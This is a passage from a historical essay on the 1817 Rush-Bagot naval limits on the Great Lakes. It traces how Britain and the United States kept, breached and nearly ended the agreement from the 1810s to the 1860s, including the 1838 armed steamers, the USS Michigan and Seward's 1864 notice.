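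The three schooners already met the one-gun limit. The Allen may not have, because the register listed two guns for each galley at Whitehall, and her crew would have had to remove one to comply. The register for January 1818, also in the U.S. Congress's *American State Papers*, still lists six galleys with two guns each. But it also repeats the 1816 gun figures for the other lake vessels, so it is poor evidence of what the Allen carried.

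The 1818 register shows that the Americans had not disposed of their fleet. It still included every lake warship from the 1816 list, among them New Orleans and Chippewa. The navy still had a captain in command at Sackets Harbor and another on Lake Champlain.

Both fleets had been shrinking since the peace. According to Malcomson, Madison ordered the navy in February 1815 to lay up every warship on the lakes not needed to enforce customs law. That May, Owen recommended that Britain keep one warship on each lake in peacetime and hold the others ready for a quick return to service. Two years later, the agreement gave Britain something close to Owen's plan and held the Americans to the same level. According to the Naval Marine Archive, the British had laid up St Lawrence two years before the agreement, contrary to the belief that they scuttled her because of it.

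The agreement itself therefore changed less than a comparison of 1814 with 1818 would suggest. It removed the last guns from the working vessels and the reason to finish the ships still under construction. In June 1815 Owen had written that if the Americans completed their two giant ships, it would be "incumbent upon us" to complete the two British ones. Neither government launched any of the four.

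The remaining work went quickly. Niles' Register, a Baltimore weekly, was reporting on it by 12 July 1817. Within a few years little remained on the lakes except stripped or unfinished hulls. In 1822 a congressman named Cooke told the House of Representatives that he understood most of the vessels there to have sunk and none to be fit for service. He noted that the cost of officers and men had not fallen to match and asked for an inquiry. By 1825 naval vessels had practically disappeared from the lakes.

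There is no sign that either government exceeded the limit before the end of 1837. The limit was easy to observe because both had wanted smaller fleets anyway, and for much of this period neither seems to have kept even the four vessels it was allowed. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of what either would have done if it had wanted a fleet.

Britain kept the means to build warships on the lakes. Captain Sir Robert Barrie ran the Kingston dockyard from 1819 to 1834, long after its ships had stopped sailing. In July 1815 Owen had planned a stone warehouse there for naval stores. According to Malcomson, it was built in the 1820s, under Barrie, and it still stands, known as the Stone Frigate. Keeping the yard did not violate the agreement, since the notes dealt only with vessels, but it suggests that Britain thought it might need warships on the lakes again.

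Other plans failed for lack of money. In September 1816 the Admiralty had favoured the mouth of the Grand River, on the north shore of Lake Erie, for a new naval base, but the government gave up the plan because of the expense of deepening the river and building a breakwater.

### Forts and canals

Britain had strong reasons to spend money on land. In March 1815 Owen travelled its supply route up the St Lawrence from Montreal to Kingston and found it poor. Before Cornwall there were ten portages, where crews had to unload their cargo and carry it around rapids. Beyond Cornwall came the Long Sault rapids and a stretch of about fifty miles, some of it within easy reach of American forces. The Americans had planned to cut the route there if the war continued into 1815.

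The National Museum of the Great Lakes' *Postscript to the War of 1812* (2012) explains that the British thought they needed naval vessels on the upper lakes to keep Americans from invading Canada again. The Niagara River broke up the route, so they also had to maintain several separate posts, which they found hard to supply and keep informed.

Britain's most expensive response was the Rideau Canal, which runs from the Ottawa River to Kingston, well away from the border. Lieutenant Colonel John By of the Royal Engineers directed the work between 1826 and 1832. It cost about £800,000, one and a half times what the navy's offices and dockyards had cost in a year of peace after 1815. In July 1826 By wrote to General Mann, his superior in London, in favour of canals large enough for lake steamers, which would be "capable of being turned into military purposes without any expense". A steamer of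 this kind counted as a merchant ship until someone put guns on it, so By's plan prepared for the end of the agreement without breaking its terms.

Work at Kingston had never entirely stopped. When Prevost halted fortification across the colonies in March 1815, he exempted the citadel on Point Henry, which overlooked the dockyard. Builders added barracks to the old fort in 1820, according to Cumberland's *The Navies on Lake Ontario in the War of 1812* (2012), a paper first read in 1907. The army then replaced the wartime works on Point Henry with the much larger Fort Henry, built between 1832 and 1837.

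The Americans did far less to defend the frontier. Monroe told Congress in December 1817 that "our own people" were the barrier on the lakes, and he saw no need for great fortifications. In 1820 the House refused to consider a western arms depot near the most exposed points of the frontier. The army demolished Fort Shelby at Detroit in 1826 and removed its garrison. By 1836 Lewis Cass, who had complained about the British searches in 1816, was Secretary of War and thought the lake frontier needed no permanent defences.

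This difference in spending reflected the imbalance Castlereagh had complained of at Ghent. The agreement equalized the two naval forces on the lakes but left the American advantage on land untouched, so Britain built forts and canals to offset it. The historian C. P. Stacey later called the idea of an unguarded frontier a myth.

### What each side could see

Neither government had inspectors, but each could learn a good deal about the other's harbours. Large warships stood in the open for months while hundreds of men worked on them, and the main yards lay on a border that people crossed constantly.

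Some of the best information came from the other government. In April 1816 Congress ordered the State Department to publish a register every two years giving the name, force and condition of every American warship and where and when it was built, and had 500 copies printed. Anyone in Washington, including Bagot, could use it to learn which lake ships the Americans had stripped and which they had left unfinished. An 1821 navy report, in the records of the Naval History and Heritage Command, set out the officers and seamen at each American naval station and the estimated yearly cost.

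Officers also saw the ships for themselves. When Yeo, the British commodore, gave up his command in March 1815, Chauncey invited him to go home by way of Sackets Harbor and New York. Yeo arranged to cross to Sackets Harbor, whose yard he had spent two years trying to outbuild. A little later Captain Francis Spilsbury, a British officer whom the Americans had just released as a prisoner of war, also returned through Sackets Harbor. He reported that the Americans were keeping only the Jones in service there and were replacing her heavy guns with lighter ones. Owen passed this on to London.

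Trade also opened the harbours to more observers. In April 1817, the month the notes were exchanged, the first steamboat on Lake Ontario began running from Sackets Harbor, where the unfinished warships New Orleans and Chippewa stood on the stocks. By the later 1830s about fifty steamers worked between Buffalo and the upper lakes. Any passenger or merchant captain could see what was happening in a naval yard. But either side could also arm the steamers in a war.

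Newspapers spread what such people saw, with mistakes. The Niagara Spectator credited its garbled August 1817 report on the British ships to "Arg.", apparently the Argus of Albany, New York. If so, its readers in Upper Canada got this news from an American paper.

Rumours could also mislead the officers. In early 1815 Owen pressed the Kingston yard to hurry because he had heard that work on the two giant American ships was far advanced. The British also received reports of a barracks at Buffalo with fifty chimneys, and a traveller told them of a planned American raid on a village in Upper Canada. By late spring Owen knew that the Americans had sent the Sackets Harbor shipwrights to the east coast and that work on the two ships seemed to have stopped.

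Some differences between ships were hard to judge even from a correct list. Owen thought that American ships of the same nominal size as his own were better because their builders had used more wood, which he said gave them "greater strength and their people better shelter".

How long it would have taken one side to discover a breach by the other depended on distance. On Lake Ontario it was probably a matter of days or weeks, since the two main yards were a short sail apart. News moved far more slowly beyond Detroit. Lieutenant Colonel Robert McDouall, who commanded the British fort at the northern end of Lake Huron, learned of the Treaty of Ghent on 11 May 1815, nearly five months after the commissioners signed it. A few extra guns on a schooner there might have gone unnoticed for a whole season. A large warship would have been much harder to hide, because her cannon and rigging had to come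 up from the lower lakes or the Atlantic.

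## What happened when Britain exceeded the limit in 1838?

In 1838 Britain committed the first known breach of the agreement by putting armed steamers on Lake Ontario and Lake Erie. Its minister in Washington admitted in writing that the steamers went beyond what the agreement allowed.

Britain exceeded the limit because of a rebellion against its rule in Upper and Lower Canada, which began late in 1837. McManus notes that historians still dispute the reasons for it. Many of the rebels fled to the United States and recruited Americans there. One group occupied Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the Caroline, carried supplies to them. In December 1837 a force from Upper Canada crossed the river in hired boats and burned the steamer at Schlosser, on the New York shore. An American named Durfee died in the attack, and Washington demanded redress.

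The rebels, who called themselves Patriots, kept raiding through 1838, mostly by water. In February they landed on islands in the Detroit River and western Lake Erie. On 29 May a band led by Bill Johnson burned the British steamer Sir Robert Peel among the Thousand Islands, where Lake Ontario flows into the St Lawrence. American sympathisers formed secret societies called Hunters' Lodges. On 11 November the steamer United States left Oswego, New York, with many raiders aboard and towed two Patriot schooners part of the way. Colonel Worth of the US Army followed, seized all three vessels at Ogdensburg and took them to Sackets Harbor, but some raiders had already landed in Canada, where the authorities soon caught them.

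### The hired steamers and Fox's note

The agreement allowed Britain one small vessel with one gun on Lake Ontario and two such vessels on the upper lakes. Colonial officials wanted more to defend against these raids, so they hired and armed merchant vessels. According to *Neutrality of the American Lakes*, they began early in 1838 with two or three schooners to guard against an invasion from Navy Island. That summer they had at least one hired steamer cruising on Lake Erie with soldiers aboard. After Johnson burned the Peel, they added several armed steamers and barges on the St Lawrence and the Canadian side of Lake Ontario. McManus, citing the historian Ron Purver, puts the British force on Lake Ontario alone at two armed steamers and three armed schooners. The hired ships still broke the agreement, because the 1817 notes forbade either side to arm extra warships as well as to build them.

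The Americans also considered using armed steamers. On 28 May 1838 the House of Representatives asked its naval committee to look into building one for Lake Erie. The Secretary of the Navy replied on 8 June that President Martin Van Buren had approved hiring or otherwise obtaining two steamers, one for each lake, and that the navy would man and equip them so "as not to interfere with existing treaties".

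John Forsyth, the US Secretary of State, raised the issue first. He invited the British minister, Henry Fox, to a meeting and pointed out that the colonial authorities were disregarding the agreement. Fox replied in writing on 25 November 1838 that Britain had found it necessary to equip "a more extensive naval armament" on the border lakes and rivers than the agreement allowed. He said its sole purpose was to guard the provinces against "a manifest and acknowledged danger", and that Britain would withdraw it "at the earliest possible period" after the danger had passed. He did not expect the United States to object.

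The agreement contained no exception for emergencies. A government that wanted more ships could end the agreement with six months' notice, but that was too slow to counter the raiders. Fox gave no notice, so Britain remained bound by a limit it was openly exceeding. He promised to withdraw the ships but set no date, which left Britain to decide when the danger was over.

The American government did not object. The danger came from American soil, and Van Buren had acknowledged this four days before Fox wrote, when he issued a proclamation against the raiders. He had also told Charles Grey, a member of the Executive Council of Lower Canada, that he wanted to do all he could to keep on good terms with Britain. In August Grey wrote home that the American government had for the first time made an apparently sincere effort to keep the frontier quiet. Van Buren would have found it awkward to protest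 against patrols aimed at men his own officers could not reliably stop. In the first week of December, armed men carried out another raid, crossing from Detroit to Windsor on the steamer Champlain and setting fire to another steamer.

Congress was less trusting. On 1 March 1839 Millard Fillmore, a congressman from Buffalo and later president, proposed extending a naval defence bill to the lakes. He had heard that the British had five armed steamers there, and the United States owned no vessel on Lake Erie. The Act passed on 3 March, a day after news arrived of bloodshed in a separate border dispute between Maine and New Brunswick. It allowed the president to build, buy or charter as many armed vessels on the northern lakes as he thought necessary if invasion came or was imminent. This power seems to have produced no lasting fleet. More than two years later, petitioners from the frontier complained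 that the only American force between Sackets Harbor and Mackinac, at the head of Lake Huron, was a 60-ton revenue cutter.

The year 1839 was quieter. General Winfield Scott, whom Van Buren had sent to the border, urged large crowds of Patriot sympathisers to respect the law. Britain seems to have taken its patrols off Lake Erie, but it kept two steamers, a schooner and several barges on Lake Ontario and the St Lawrence until ice ended the season. That autumn Forsyth told Fox in conversation that the reasons given in the note for exceeding the limit no longer existed, and that the president expected Britain to return to it. Fox promised to report this to London. He thought that if the winter passed without new raids, neither government would have good reason to keep a larger force than the agreement allowed.

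### What Congress learned in 1840

On 9 March 1840 the House asked Van Buren whether Britain had sought to end the agreement and, if not, whether the British authorities had violated it. This was the closest either country had come to a formal check on compliance. Three days later Senator John Norvell of Michigan asked for an account of British preparations along the whole frontier. He had heard that Britain was building one or two steam frigates on Lakes Ontario and Erie, and he said nobody could believe they would be limited to 100 tons and one gun each. He accused Britain of using negotiations to hide its preparations. In April the House also asked about British troops and forts.

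Van Buren sent the first answers on 28 March. Forsyth reported that Britain had never asked to end the agreement, and he enclosed Fox's note. The War Department then wrote to its officers along the border, and Van Buren passed on their replies on 29 June. Nobody asked the Navy Department, probably because it had no officers on the lakes. The main claims, from Fillmore's speech to the reports of the following year, were these:

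| Date | Who reported | What they said about British vessels |
|---|---|---|
| March 1839 | Fillmore, from information given to him | One armed steamer on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain, three on the upper lakes |
| March 1840 | Norvell, from rumour | One or two steam frigates under construction on Lakes Ontario and Erie |
| March 1840 | General Scott | No armed vessel above Detroit for many years; one or two hired steamers on Lake Erie in 1838 and none heard of there in 1839; two steamers, a schooner and barges on Lake Ontario and the St Lawrence in 1839 |
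| June 1840 | Colonel Bankhead | A large steamer under construction at Niagara in autumn 1839; a steamboat under naval officers on Lake Ontario; two steamboats on Lake Erie, first hired from Buffalo owners and then bought |
| June 1840 | Colonel Crane, at Buffalo | Rumours of armed steamers at Chippewa, but only ordinary steamboats when he inquired; hearsay about a revenue steamer on Lake Ontario |
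| June 1840 | Colonel Pierce, at Plattsburgh | No force on Lake Champlain in breach of the agreement, and probably none since 1817 |
| September 1841 | A US marshal, through the governor of New York | Two steam warships of 500 tons each at Chippewa, one of them prepared for 18 guns |

The officers' reports to Congress were much less alarming than Norvell's account, and Callahan concluded that the British had made no extensive naval preparations. The officers counted vessels, mostly from second-hand information, but as Callahan reports their answers, none of them gave the tonnage or number of guns of any British ship. Congress therefore could not tell from the counts whether a steamer exceeded the agreement's limits on tonnage and guns. Bankhead wrote that he had no information of a violation, but he described a steamboat on Lake Ontario under naval officers and another large steamer being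 built for government service.

The replies also conflicted. Pierce's answer cast doubt on Fillmore's claim about a steamer on Lake Champlain, and Pierce was better placed to know. Scott had heard of no armed British vessel on Lake Erie in 1839, while Bankhead's sources told him that two government steamboats were there that summer. Both could have been right if the boats were unarmed. Crane, who was nearest to Chippewa, investigated the rumours and found nothing to support them. Just over a year later, two large war steamers were at Chippewa, and the vessel Bankhead had heard about at Niagara may have been one of them.

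Colonel Brady replied from Detroit that he had not known the agreement existed. Callahan thought many others must have been unaware of it after twenty years in which neither navy kept much on the lakes, and he suggested that some of the British build-up of 1838 might have been made in ignorance too. No one had to make reports or carry out inspections that would have reminded them of the limit.

The same officers found it easier to report on land defences, which the agreement did not cover. Britain had strengthened its fortifications at Malden, Kingston, Isle aux Noix and other points. It had 20,000 regular troops in the provinces, two-thirds of whom had arrived since the spring of 1838. The officers understood that these preparations were meant to suppress rebellion, and none suggested an attack on the United States. The alarm in Congress, which had never been universal, died down. Former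 President John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, told the House that he saw no danger of war with Britain for years to come.

### The steamers at Chippewa

The Caroline affair soon revived the alarm. In November 1840 Alexander McLeod, a deputy sheriff from Upper Canada, came to New York State and boasted that he had killed Durfee. State officers jailed him on charges of murder and arson. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, told Fox to treat the burning of the Caroline as an act of the British government, but New York refused to release McLeod.

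In August 1841, with McLeod awaiting trial, Senator William Allen of Ohio proposed $100,000 for armed steamers on Lake Erie. He had heard that Britain had two there, and argued that "armed steamers were necessary to watch armed steamers". Senator Evans of Maine objected that the agreement restricted such ships. Augustus Porter of Michigan was ready to vote for the money. He said Americans owned thirty or forty lake steamers of 200 to 800 tons, but doubted that merchant ships could match the two 400-ton armed steamers that newspapers said Britain had just built. William Woodbridge, also of Michigan, thought Britain had kept to the spirit of the agreement and wanted the law to forbid anything that would violate it.

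The Senate accepted the money with a condition close to the one Woodbridge wanted. The president could spend it on vessels that he thought proper and that the treaty with Britain authorised. Senator Levi Woodbury argued that the government did not need to build a ship. It could store cannon in the lake cities and put them on merchant steamers if an attack threatened. The agreement would have allowed this, since it set no limit on guns ashore. The bill became law on 9 September.

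Eight days later William Seward, the governor of New York, sent Daniel Webster, the new Secretary of State, a US marshal's description of the British steamers Minos and Toronto at Chippewa, on the Niagara River. The Minos measured 500 tons, five times the limit, and had a deck mounting ready for a gun that fired 68-pound shot. Seward asked whether Britain had given notice to end the agreement, arguing that its preparations showed it did not intend to keep to the terms. On 22 September he wrote more cautiously that the ships were presumably meant to suppress unrest in Canada. But he added that Britain was preparing them in view of the American shore, and that many New Yorkers saw them as a threat.

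Nobody could tell what the ships were for just by seeing them. The British fears had some basis. Seward's own agent reported that secret societies along the southern shores of the lakes were collecting powder and small cannon for a revolution in Canada. That month someone tried to blow up a lock on the Welland Canal, which by then bypassed Niagara Falls, and men on Navy Island fired on the two steamers with a field gun taken from the American side.

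Washington had little to respond with. The Navy Department told Webster on 23 September that it had no cannon on Lake Erie or Lake Ontario, though it could send some by canal from New York. Seward favoured plans that, according to General Scott, the president had recently received. They called for buying and fitting out four steamboats for Lake Erie and two for Lake Champlain, and for finishing the large warship on the stocks at Sackets Harbor, evidently the New Orleans, as a steamer. Completing her would have been the kind of breakout from the agreement that her preservation had left possible.

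Webster wrote to Fox first, on 25 September, asking for an assurance that Britain would use the ships, if it used them at all, only to guard its provinces against attack. Fox told him in conversation that the explanation of 1838 still applied, but sent no written answer. In October a jury acquitted McLeod after evidence that he had not been present when Durfee died. The risk of war fell, but the ships stayed on the lakes.

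On 29 November Webster wrote again, more firmly. He said the United States had not complained in 1838 because Britain had then faced a clear and urgent need to defend itself. The United States could not accept ships fit for attack that were justified only by "a vague and indefinite apprehension of future danger". He argued that the agreement barred building such vessels as well as equipping them, and insisted that both sides observe it equally strictly.

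Fox replied the next day that armed bands in the United States still threatened Canada and that American efforts to suppress them, though made in good faith, had not succeeded. He said he would ask London whether it wished to continue the agreement or end it after due notice. On 31 March 1842 the Foreign Office answered that Britain was anxious to keep its engagements, but that the rebellion and the support it had received across the border "obviously justified an exception" to the strict terms. It said that it had not yet been safe to reduce the force and that it trusted the United States would not insist. Britain still set no date for ending the excess, which Fox had called temporary nearly three and a half years earlier.

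### The Michigan

While Webster was asking for strict compliance, the US Navy was preparing a ship of its own, the USS Michigan. The paddle steamer was the Navy's first iron-hulled warship. According to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Iron Lady of Erie* (1998), work on the project began on 27 November 1841, two days before Webster's firmer note.

The navy awarded the contract in May 1842 to a Pittsburgh firm, Stackhouse and Tomlinson. According to a 1961 article in the magazine *Telescope*, the government built the ship because Navy Secretary Abel Upshur was worried by three new British warships on the lakes, and because it welcomed a chance to spend money on the iron industry west of the Appalachians. The builders assembled the hull and engines in Pittsburgh, tested them, took them apart and sent them to Erie, Pennsylvania.

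Sources disagree about when the *Michigan* was launched. McManus gives 1842, the year of the contract, and Callahan says she was assembled at Erie in 1844, the year she entered service. December 1843 is better supported. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Michigan I (SwStr)*, she slid about fifty feet on the first attempt and stuck. Everyone went home, and she was found afloat the next morning. The Erie Maritime Museum's *U.S. Paddle Frigate Michigan* accordingly dates the launch to both 4 and 5 December.

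The *Michigan* measured 582 tons, nearly six times the limit. According to *MICHIGAN, U.S.S. (1843, Naval Vessel)*, a record of her career, she carried two 68-pounders that fired explosive shells and four 32-pounder carronades. She alone had more guns than the agreement allowed either side on all the lakes combined. Webster read the agreement as barring building as well as arming, so by his interpretation she violated it before the navy armed her. She also appears not to have met the condition that Congress had attached to the money.

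Richard Pakenham, Fox's successor, protested against the USS Michigan on 23 July 1844, two months before the navy commissioned her. Secretary of State John C. Calhoun replied about six weeks later. According to the Marine Review's *War Vessels on the Lakes* (1892), he was conciliatory but pointed out that American naval officers had reported two formidable British warships on the lakes, the Mohawk and the Cherokee.

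Accounts of the outcome differ. *Telescope* reports that both governments agreed to keep one gun each, and that John Mason, by then Secretary of the Navy, then ordered the Michigan's battery cut from six guns to a single 32-pounder carronade. *MICHIGAN, U.S.S. (1843, Naval Vessel)* also reports a reduction to one gun, but describes it as an 18-pounder, the size the agreement allowed. The *Marine Review* reports that nothing came of the correspondence. The sources could all be partly right if Mason reduced the guns on his own authority to calm the British, without any settlement between the governments. The ship stayed the same size and could have taken the other guns back on board in a war.

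### Did the two governments change the limit?

McManus treats the Michigan as the first "modernization" of the agreement. He says both governments saw that wooden ships were becoming obsolete and agreed to pay more attention to guns than to tonnage. The cut to one gun fits his view, and a limit of 100 tons made little sense for steamers, since an engine and its coal took up much of a small hull.

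The evidence that they agreed on this is weak, however. McManus cites no exchange in which they did so. Callahan mentions Mason's suggestion that the agreement might be revised, but thought the British had probably not replied. The record contains a British protest and an American answer pointing to British ships, then nothing further. By then each government had put ships on the lakes that it could not justify under the agreement, so neither was in a strong position to insist on it.

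Britain also had little to gain by pressing harder. If the dispute ended the agreement, the Americans could build warships freely. McManus quotes Lord Stanley, the colonial secretary, telling colleagues that in a war it would be "hopeless to maintain a naval superiority of the Lakes" against the local advantages of the United States. Castlereagh had feared the same thing in 1816, before American merchants had dozens of steamers there.

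In 1838 Washington tolerated the British breach, which Fox had explained rather than denied, and accepted its cause. By late 1841 it no longer accepted that cause, and it then built the Michigan, a larger ship than the agreement allowed. Callahan attributes the money for the Michigan directly to Britain's decision to keep its extra force on the lakes after the raids, which makes the ship a matching breach. But the United States built only one such ship, although the Act of 1839 would have let the president build many more in an emergency, and it never finished the New Orleans.

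The British force eventually shrank. In January 1848 Washington asked to send two iron steamers, the Dallas and the Jefferson, to the Atlantic through the British canals. They had been enforcing customs law on the lakes, where two small schooners replaced them. Britain agreed and waived the canal charges. Callahan doubted that the Americans would have given up these ships without trusting Britain to keep to the spirit of the agreement. In 1850 the politician Richard Cobden, who held up the agreement as a model for Britain and France, said that Britain had only "one crazy English hulk" left on the lakes. Two years later an American navy official reported that the British had ordered all their former lake warships dismantled.

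The Michigan stayed, but the British did not consider the question of her size settled. In April 1857 the British minister, Lord Napier, complained to Secretary of State Lewis Cass that an American armed vessel in the Detroit River was larger and more heavily armed than the agreement allowed. Cass had himself complained about British naval officers on the same river in 1816. Napier would have had no reason to mention the vessel's size if the two governments had agreed in 1844 that only guns mattered.

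## Why did the United States give notice in 1864 and then withdraw it?

On 23 November 1864 the United States formally told Britain that in six months it would consider itself free to strengthen its navy on the lakes. Neither government has used the notice clause at any other time. The trouble was that armed men were using British North America as a base for attacks on the United States, the reverse of the situation in 1838. Washington withdrew the notice fifteen weeks after giving it.

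Since April 1861 the United States had been fighting the Confederacy, the Southern slave states that had tried to leave the country. Britain declared itself neutral that May, so Confederate agents could live in its colonies and plot there. They hoped raids across the border would draw the United States into a war with Britain, which might save the Confederacy.

In November 1863 Lord Monck, the governor general, warned of a plot against Johnson's Island, a prison camp near Sandusky, Ohio, but the plotters never carried it out. Early in 1864 Americans reported two hostile steamers in Canadian waters, one of them with 24 guns. On 19 March Monck asked London for five small warships. He reasoned that the agreement kept the Americans from protecting their own shipping, so Britain had a duty to keep raiders out of its harbours. An agent he sent to look for the two steamers found neither. Monck still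 wanted one British vessel on each of Lakes Ontario, Erie and Huron to calm the rumours, but London never sent any.

Some congressmen already wanted to end the agreement for other reasons. Rufus Spalding of Ohio argued that it had become unequal, because British canals now let gunboats reach the lakes from the Atlantic while the Americans had no such route. He also wanted a navy yard on the lakes, but officials had objected that the agreement prevented it. Yet in June 1862 Britain's own lawyers had advised the Foreign Office that the agreement covered only vessels afloat, so naval depots on shore would not break it, according to a copy in the Public Record Office in London. Congress evidently did not know of this. On 18 June 1864 the House passed Spalding's resolution directing the president to give notice, but the Senate did not take it up. When the British minister, Lord Lyons, expressed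 alarm in August, Secretary of State William Seward told him that the government had no present intention of ending the agreement.

### Two raids and a notice

On 19 September 1864 Confederates boarded the steamboat Philo Parsons, which was carrying passengers from Detroit to Sandusky, and seized it on Lake Erie. They planned to join others in capturing the USS Michigan, the only American warship on the lakes, and then to free the prisoners on Johnson's Island and attack the lake cities. They captured a second steamer, the Island Queen, but the plan to take the Michigan failed, and they left the Parsons sinking on the British side of the Detroit River.

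A week later Seward's son Frederick, the assistant secretary of state, told the British legation that the United States had to enlarge its "observing force" on the lakes for a time. The U.S. government chartered two steamers, the Hector and the Winslow, for the revenue service. Seward had told the Treasury in May that he did not accept that the agreement limited revenue vessels, so Washington could argue that the steamers did not violate it.

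On 19 October about twenty-five Confederates crossed the border into St Albans, Vermont, robbed its banks, mortally wounded a man and escaped to Canada on stolen horses. A telegram to the War Department that day, reprinted in *Today in History*, reported that they had killed several citizens. Canadian authorities arrested the raiders, but news of the raid reached Seward just as he was finishing his account of the Lake Erie affair.

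On 24 October Seward instructed Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, to give notice that after six months the United States would consider itself free to add to its naval force on the lakes if it judged that conditions required it. The House had voted in June to end the agreement outright, but Seward claimed only the freedom to exceed its limits.

Charles Francis Adams was the son of John Quincy Adams, who had proposed the limit to Castlereagh in 1816. *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1864* records that he sent the notice to Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, on 23 November. He wrongly thought the limit came from the peace treaty of 1814. He also wrote that Britain's failure to enforce its neutrality was bad enough to justify war, but that a declaration of war "would only be playing into the rebel hands". The notice let the government respond to the raids without declaring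 the war the Confederates wanted.

In the note, Adams argued that neither government could have foreseen in 1817 that a third party, hostile to both, would take advantage of the limit. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that he also gave a cordial assurance that the United States would want to return to the old arrangement as soon as the war ended. The magazine dated the notice to October, probably because Seward had given Lyons a copy of his instruction for information. But the six months ran from the formal notice and ended on 23 May 1865.

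Russell answered on 26 November in a despatch to Lyons, but the legation did not pass it to Seward until 17 December. Seward promised Russell's suggestions "an attentive consideration" in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Burnley*, dated 10 January.

### The crisis of December

By then relations were much worse. On 13 December a judge in Montreal released the St Albans raiders on technical grounds, and the police gave them back about $90,000 of the stolen money. In *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*, written on 19 December, Seward described what followed. General John Dix, who commanded the eastern part of the frontier, ordered his officers to pursue any future raiders into Canada, and President Abraham Lincoln revoked the order within days. The House voted to end the Reciprocity Treaty of 1854, which let many goods cross the border duty-free. Congress authorised six armed steam cutters for the lakes. Seward's department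 required travellers from Canada, including people who commuted daily, to carry passports.

Seward wrote that Americans near the border could not sleep for fear of fire, robbery and murder. Some of the fear came from false reports. On 30 October the American consul in Toronto had telegraphed that a hundred armed men were on their way to burn Detroit. Churches there sent their congregations home and the mayor had to disperse the crowds, but the armed men never came. The commander of the Michigan suspected that people were spreading such rumours just to frighten others.

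Congress took up the notice in January 1865. Some members believed that the executive could not end the agreement without legislative approval. In the Senate, Charles Sumner had already called the agreement an "anomalous, abnormal" arrangement that Congress could easily abrogate. But several congressmen who voted to ratify the notice disliked the idea of warships on the lakes and hoped the president would soon negotiate a renewal. The resolution became law on 9 February.

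The notice also alarmed Britain and Canada. Britain appears to have prepared guns for new naval forces on the lakes. A member of the Canadian parliament said in March that he was glad to see the agreement end, and that gunboats would be on the lakes before the end of the year. A speaker in the Commons cited a letter from New York as evidence that the Americans were having gunboats built in London for the lakes. But the Americans had built no warship for the lakes, and The Spectator could find no violation of the limit as late as 11 February.

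### Why Seward withdrew it

On 8 March 1865 Seward announced that the United States would keep to the agreement, and he lifted the passport rule for Canada the same day. Lincoln's *Executive Order* on passports, which Seward signed, gave as the reason that the British and Canadian governments had taken steps to prevent raids and that the president expected those efforts to continue. The Canadian parliament had passed a law on 6 February against people who used the province to attack a neighbouring country, and Monck had stationed troops along the frontier. Russell had also told the Confederate agents in Europe that operations from Canada must stop.

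An attack from Canada had also become less likely and less dangerous after Union forces captured Fort Fisher in North Carolina in January 1865 and closed Wilmington, the port it guarded, to Confederate shipping. Adams had promised a return to the limit once the war ended, but Seward withdrew the notice a month before the main Confederate army surrendered. Canada's new measures seem the best explanation for the timing.

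Russell had not expected to keep the agreement in its old form. In February he told Adams that they should consider a replacement. On 23 March, in a speech printed as *Relations with the United States*, he told the Lords that the seizures on Lake Erie "completely justify" the notice. He hoped that both sides might keep a small force there for police work. The same day, while the Commons was debating the defence of Canada, the colonial secretary learned that Seward had withdrawn the notice.

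British officials still wanted a clearer withdrawal, because a government that had only suspended its notice might later claim that the six months had already passed. Sir Frederick Bruce, the new British minister, wrote that Britain understood the notice to be withdrawn absolutely, and that ending the agreement would require a new six months' notice. In *Mr. Seward to Sir F. Bruce*, Seward confirmed that this was what the United States intended. Bruce probably wrote in June or later, since the list of letters in the State Department's *Papers Relating to Foreign Affairs* shows no such note up to late May. If so, the two governments settled the point after the original deadline had passed.

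### What the six months did

Seward needed only a single letter to invoke the notice clause, but the clause was poorly suited to an emergency, as it would have been for Britain in 1838. The raid on Lake Erie took place eight months before the United States could lawfully have launched a larger warship there, and the danger was nearly over by the time Congress approved the notice. In the meantime, the government relied on chartered steamers and troops to protect the lakes. On election day in November 1864, it put 7,000 soldiers aboard lake steamers, ready to go wherever raiders appeared.

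The delay did the Americans little harm because it fell mostly in winter, when ice stops navigation on the lakes. It was more useful to Britain, because London and the Canadian government knew what Washington wanted and had until May to show that they could stop the raids. Canada passed its new law eleven weeks after Adams delivered the notice.

It is hard to say how much the lake notice contributed, because Seward was pressing Canada in several ways at once. The passport rule disrupted daily life along the border, and losing free trade would have harmed Canada much more than a few American gunboats. Dix's order had also shown how easily an American officer might start a war. The notice probably mattered most in London, where ministers had wanted in August to keep the agreement and now faced a date on which it could end.

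The United States also gave notice that winter to end the Reciprocity Treaty. In a resolution reproduced by Digital Archive Ontario, which Lincoln approved on 18 January, Congress declared that the treaty no longer served American interests. Adams delivered the notice in March, and its twelve-month term was twice as long as that of the notice on the lake agreement. Russell hoped to negotiate new terms in that time, but the treaty ended in 1866. Canada could pass a law against raiders, but it had no such simple way to satisfy Americans who thought the trade terms unfair. The waiting period saved the lake agreement because the other side could remedy Seward's complaint and he was willing to stay in the agreement.

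### Had Congress already ended the agreement?

Seward withdrew the notice without asking Congress, which had ratified it four weeks earlier. This raised the question of whether the agreement still existed in American law. In 1878 Richard Thompson, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to sell the worn-out Michigan and put the money towards a new ship. The State Department told him that the agreement was still in force, but he wrote that the matter "must rest upon the decision of Congress" (quoted in Callahan). Congress did not act, and the navy kept the Michigan.

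Shipbuilders on the lakes reopened the question of whether the agreement was still in force in 1892, because they wanted contracts to build warships for the ocean fleet. According to the Marine Record's *Lake Ship-Builders*, the Solicitor of the Treasury held that Congress had formally abrogated the agreement on 9 February 1865, and that Seward's later arrangement with Britain was void because Congress had never ratified it. The Senate asked for information that April, and on 7 December President Benjamin Harrison sent it a report by his Secretary of State, John Foster. According to the Marine Record's summary, Foster told Congress that the agreement was still in force.

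Foster had the better case. The agreement could end only six months after notice, and Seward withdrew the notice with eleven weeks left. Britain, the only other party, accepted the withdrawal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly allows a state to revoke such a notice before it takes effect. Congress had approved the notice after the president gave it, but had not set a date for the agreement to end.

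The Solicitor's argument, which concerned American law, is harder to dismiss. If Congress's vote made the notice an act of the whole government, a Secretary of State arguably could not undo it alone. As Hessel (2016) points out in the Yale Law Journal, the US Constitution sets out how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. The Supreme Court considered the issue in 1979, when senators challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but only one justice ruled on the substance. The courts never had to decide the question for the lakes, because no later Congress tried to enforce the 1865 vote.

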